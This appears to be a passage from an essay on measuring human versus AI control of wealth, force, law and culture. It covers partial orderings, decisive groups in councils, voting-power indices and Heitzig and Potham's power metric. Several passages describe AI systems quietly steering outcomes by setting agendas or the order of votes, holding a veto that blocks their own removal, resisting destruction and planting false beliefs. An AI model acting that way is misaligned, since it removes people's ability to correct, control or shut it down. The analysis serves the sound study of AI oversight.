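One argument for measuring a separate AI share of GDP is that economists usually divide income between labour and capital. If AI systems ran a company without human supervision, its profits would count as capital income, just like the profits of a company that people ran.

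Force has no row of its own. If an analyst averaged the human shares of law and force in profile A into one figure for the state, the result would be 0.45. That looks like a moderate problem with government, but in profile A humans have lost control of the army. Any published profile should therefore list force separately.

Like figures on AI adoption, these indicators don't distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list making this distinction as an open problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, shows why the distinction matters for the indicator on content. People working with AI may produce work that expresses different values from the work they would produce alone. If they outcompete people who work without AI, the culture could drift away from human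 values even though a person is credited with every article and song.

Readers of the published profiles still have to weigh the domains themselves to judge whether A or B leaves humans with more control, and they may not do this better than a formula would. Many will probably focus on whichever domain has recently been in the news.

### Describing power between pairs of actors

Shares also leave out who has power over whom. *The AI Power Disparity Index* calls it "futile" to develop a single, absolute measure of one actor's power over many others, for much the same reasons as Baldwin. It describes each relation between two actors separately, using six dimensions:

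- the resources that the first actor has, called *bases*
- the *means* by which it can use them
- the *scope*, or which of the second actor's actions it can affect
- the *degree*, or how much it can change the probability of each action
- the cost to the first actor of exerting influence
- the cost to the second actor of complying

The proposal starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations and 72 entries. The proposal leaves out AI systems because it concerns the people and organisations that shape AI. Adding AI systems as a fifth group would make 20 relations and 120 entries.

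This much detail can distinguish two versions of case A. Human owners who can cut off the army's fuel can greatly change the probability that it obeys them while giving up little, but they can hardly change that probability if the army has its own supply. The shares in A and B describe only the bases, so someone would have to investigate the other five dimensions before comparing the two cases.

The proposal rejects a single number but allows analysts to aggregate an actor's relations into an overall power profile. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because analysts could combine degrees of influence across relations without adding degrees to costs. It includes a warning that the six dimensions may not be commensurable. Baldwin's and Kitchen's objections to totals would apply again if someone combined all six into one figure.

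The proposal recommends choosing the indicators with the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until their answers stop changing. Anonymity helps because people from powerful companies might otherwise dominate a discussion of their own companies' power. However, experts can agree on a wrong answer, so the indicators would still need to be checked against events.

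### Ranking only the clear cases

Some comparisons don't need a precise formula. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) observed that economists had mostly studied two extremes, in which people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He worked out the cases in between. If welfare could not be compared at all, nobody could say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, which Sen thought was absurd. We may not know exactly how to weigh Nero's gain against their losses, but their losses are greater under every reasonable set of weights.

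Human control can be compared without choosing a single aggregation rule. People first agree on a class of rules they regard as defensible, then rank one profile of control over wealth, force, law and culture above another only if every rule in the class does. The result is a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs unranked. *Partial Orderings* (Anderson, 2019) describes this procedure for measures of wellbeing and calls an ordering unambiguous when all the functions in the relevant class agree on it.

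If the class contains every rule under which a higher share never lowers the score, one profile ranks above another only when it is at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. If the shares in two profiles were independent and random, the chance that one was higher in all four domains would be $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one in eight. With the five kinds of power in *The Digital Gorilla*, it would be one in sixteen. Real shares probably rise and fall together to some extent, which would make such rankings more common, but neither A nor B ranks above the other.

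Restricting the weights and the exponent of the power mean makes it possible to rank more pairs of profiles. Suppose people agree that each domain should get between 15 and 40 percent of the weight, and that the exponent should lie between −1 and 1. Profile A then scores anywhere from 0.21 to 0.74, while Profile B always scores 0.60. The two are still unranked because A can score higher or lower than B.

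Each of these rules gives a profile with equal shares a score equal to that share. The range for A therefore means that everyone who accepts the class must agree that humans have more control in A than if they held 0.20 of everything, and less than if they held 0.75 of everything. *Value driven multidimensional welfare analysis* (Argyris et al., 2023) takes a related approach to welfare. It adds a measurement scale to this sort of ranking, so that analysts can compare a population with meaningful benchmarks as well as with other populations.

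Ranges are a poor way to compare two uneven profiles, though. A profile with 0.85 of wealth, 0.75 of law, 0.75 of culture and 0.08 of force would score between 0.17 and 0.69. This range overlaps most of profile A's, yet profile A is higher in every domain and scores higher under every rule. Analysts have to compare the two profiles under one rule at a time.

The method also shows which disagreements matter. If everyone agreed to give force more than 37.5 percent of the weight, B would rank above A under every rule in this class, so they wouldn't need to agree on the exponent or on how to divide the remaining weight.

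A partial ordering that leaves A and B unranked does not help a government that has to choose between them. Sen argues in *The importance of incompleteness* that theories of choice should allow for incomplete preferences, and that such preferences can arise from rational reflection. This seems right for control too. The government may still have to choose, but it would need to defend its choice with reasons about force and wealth rather than a difference of 0.05 between two averages.

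### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They look for the *decisive groups* in each decision, the sets of participants whose agreement is enough to settle it. A decisive group is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose tracking over time how decisive groups are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

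Suppose a council has seven members and needs four votes to pass anything. There are 35 ways to choose four members out of seven, so it has 35 minimal decisive groups. If five members are humans and two are AI systems, only 5 of the 35 groups are entirely human. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace humans one at a time.

| Humans | AI systems | Human share of seats | All-human minimal groups | All-AI minimal groups |
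|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 35 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |

The human share of seats falls by the same amount each time, but the number of all-human groups falls fastest at the start. With five humans, four can pass a decision without an AI system even if the fifth disagrees, but with only four, they all have to agree. The number of all-human groups, unlike the human share of seats, therefore indicates how much humans can disagree before they need an AI system's vote.

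If one AI system has a veto in the earlier example of five humans and two AI systems, every decisive group must include that system and three of the other six members. None of the 20 minimal groups is entirely human, even though humans are the majority. The AI systems can't pass anything by themselves either, since they need at least two human votes. Humans can block every new decision but can't make one that the AI system with the veto opposes, including a decision to abolish the veto.

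Political scientists have several *power indices* that could turn this back into a number. The *Banzhaf index*, which *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is based on how often a member's vote changes the result. In the seven-member council without a veto, each member's vote changes the result in 20 of the 64 ways the others could vote. With the veto, this rises to 42 of 64 for the AI system that has it and falls to 10 of 64 for everyone else. The five humans' share of the total power falls from 0.71 to 0.49.

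The *Shapley–Shubik index* imagines members joining a group in random order and counts how often each one turns a losing group into a winning one. The human share falls to 0.36 on that index. Dan Felsenthal proposed an index that includes only the smallest winning groups. If those groups count equally and the members of each divide its power equally, the human share is 0.625. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) says that no single index is a universal choice. So even for one council whose rules are completely known, experts can report that humans hold 36, 49 or 62.5 percent of the power. Each figure is a correct answer to a different question, and the list of decisive groups is more informative than any of them.

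Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could erode human agency. Humans can lose their places in decision-making, AI systems can gain places, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Replacing a human council member with an AI system combines the first two. An AI system can control the agenda without a seat on the council. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this kind of control practically invisible, because people never learn about the options an AI system has excluded.

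An AI system may not even have to exclude anything. Suppose three people must decide whether to keep, amend or repeal a law, and they rank the options like this:

- The first prefers keeping it to amending it, and amending it to repealing it.
- The second prefers amending it to repealing it, and repealing it to keeping it.
- The third prefers repealing it to keeping it, and keeping it to amending it.

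An AI system that sets the order of votes can choose the outcome even if humans cast every vote and make up every decisive group. Suppose one majority prefers keeping a law to amending it, another prefers amending it to repealing it, and a third prefers repealing it to keeping it. If the AI system arranges a vote between amending and repealing first, amending wins and then loses to keeping. By choosing a different first vote, it could make either of the other options win.

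The composition of decisive groups isn't enough to measure human control, so Boudreaux suggests also looking at trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal group is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux says humans might not recover from it because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be costly. But the mathematical definition doesn't require the group to contain any AI systems, so three generals who decided everything would also fit it. Anyone using the end state as a warning about AI would still have to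 check who is in the group.

The main difficulty is applying the model beyond councils and parliaments. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, institutions and the spread of ideas. People don't settle their beliefs by voting, so it isn't clear what a decisive group for culture would be.

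The model compares profiles A and B decision by decision, rather than by which leaves humans with more control overall. In A, humans could probably set school budgets without any AI system's consent, but they couldn't disband the army if the AI systems running it refused. In B, they might be able to do both if a majority of the force is enough to enforce a decision. The shares alone don't show whether it is enough, since an AI system with 0.40 of the force might also hold a veto.

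### What people can achieve

Voting power is closely related to freedom of choice. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) shows that on a yes-or-no question, the expected number of outcomes a member can choose between is 1 plus the probability that their vote is decisive. In the seven-member council, that number falls from 1.31 to 1.16 for each human when one AI system gets a veto. Heitzig and Potham base their measure of power on a similar idea, but count the goals people can reach by any means, not only by voting.

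*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a goal as a set of states of the world that someone might want. Its estimates of how likely a person is to reach each goal allow for mistakes, habits and uncertainty about what others will do. It also assumes that people plan as though an AI system will do the worst thing it hasn't committed to avoid. The system can therefore increase people's power by making binding promises. Offering more options can reduce their power, because people choose badly when there are many.

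One bit of individual power is a free choice between two outcomes. To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. They derive this form in their 2026 paper from a list of requirements. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, provided that the weaker one doesn't overtake the stronger. Further formulas combine different times and uncertain futures, and penalise both large swings in power over time and uncertainty.

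The 2025 paper sets $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have one such choice (one bit) each and one of them loses it, no gain by the other can make up for the loss. The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have one bit each, taking away one person's choice raises the total when the other two each get more than four options. The 2026 paper gives a general condition: $k$ other people with one bit each can't make up for the loss if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. To meet this condition in a world of eight billion people, $\xi$ would have to be about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. The choice between an average and a minimum, which arose earlier for domains, therefore also arises for people.

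This measure needs no weights for domains, but the list of goals can have the same effect as weights. Suppose a person has eight possible goals, and AI systems would oppose some of them by force. In case A the person reaches an unopposed goal with probability 0.9 and an opposed one with probability 0.1. In case B the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, power depends on the sum of the squared probabilities:

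| Goals on the list | Power in A | Power in B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 unopposed, 2 opposed | 2.29 bits | 1.87 bits |
| 3 unopposed, 5 opposed | 1.31 bits | 1.71 bits |

So A is ahead on the first list and B on the second. Someone who wanted A to win could add more peaceful goals, such as opening one more kind of shop. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. That would make the list harder to rig by hand, but the result would then depend on an AI system's understanding of human life.

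Another problem is that the measure needs a model of the world. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid with one simulated human, a robot and a locked door. The human wanted to reach a particular square behind the door, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour without anyone telling the robot what the human wants. But the researchers had all the rules of the grid, whereas nobody knows the probability that a person in case A could change a law about the army. Estimating it would require the same facts about conversion that a weighted score lacks.

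Even with a perfect model, the measure could miss some losses of control. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that maximises it to let people pause it in most situations but to stop them from destroying it, because people would permanently lose its help. Someone who thinks humans should always be able to get rid of an AI system would count that as a loss of control, however many goals the system helped them reach. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. The measure also counts goals that people *might* have, so it doesn't fall when AI systems shape which goals they actually have, which is the main worry about culture.

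$P$ also depends on population size. If the number of people doubles and everyone has as much power as before, $P$ drops by one bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics could cause problems in very large settings. Comparing futures with different numbers of people would require a correction, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

### Whether to keep a headline number anyway

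These alternatives are harder to explain than one number, which is a real disadvantage. A minister or a newspaper editor can remember that human control fell from 0.65 to 0.60, but probably not 120 entries about pairs of actors. *The AI Power Disparity Index* gives an encouraging example of the effect of publicity. AI developers became more transparent on average after the Foundation Model Transparency Index started scoring them on how much they disclosed. A published number also makes it harder for a government to claim that nothing has changed.

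The proposal also cites the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to assess the risk of monopoly. They calculate it by squaring each company's share of a market and adding up the results. This is a good precedent for an alarm level, but a limited one. All the shares are of the same market, so the authorities don't have to weigh different things against each other, as a single score for wealth, force, law and culture would require.

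People may manage the number instead of what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a government in case A promises to raise the equal-weight average from 0.65 to 0.70. It could do this by raising the human shares of law and culture from 0.80 to 0.90 while AI systems keep control of the army. It might raise the share of law just by having officials sign more documents that AI systems wrote. The government would meet its target, but humans would be about as vulnerable as before. Using the lowest share as the score would direct attention to the army, but officials could then argue about how to measure force.

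Heitzig and Potham don't want an AI system to push their measure of power as high as possible. The measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and a system that fully maximised it could drive those aspects to undesirable levels. They recommend "soft" maximisation, in which the system favours actions that score well without always choosing the highest-scoring one. Governments can similarly discourage officials from maximising a headline score by not tying money or promotions to it.

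The best approach is probably to publish a headline number to draw attention and attach any legal duties to its parts. As in Sahoo's scheme for culture, a large enough fall in one part, such as the human share of force, could require a review whatever the average was. The disappearance of the last all-human decisive group from a body that controls weapons or elections could also require one. The headline number could be published with its range, so that A would appear as 0.65 with defensible values from 0.21 to 0.74. Many journalists would drop the range, but that would matter less if the rules about armies didn't depend on the average.

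Another possible headline figure is the number of domains in which the human share fell during the year. It needs no weights or common unit, and it would show a slow decline that spread across all four domains. But it would count a fall of 0.02 in culture the same as a fall of 0.50 in force, so it would need a separate alarm for large losses in a single domain. If humans were moving from case B to case A, the count would show one domain getting worse and three getting better, and only the alarm for force would give a warning.
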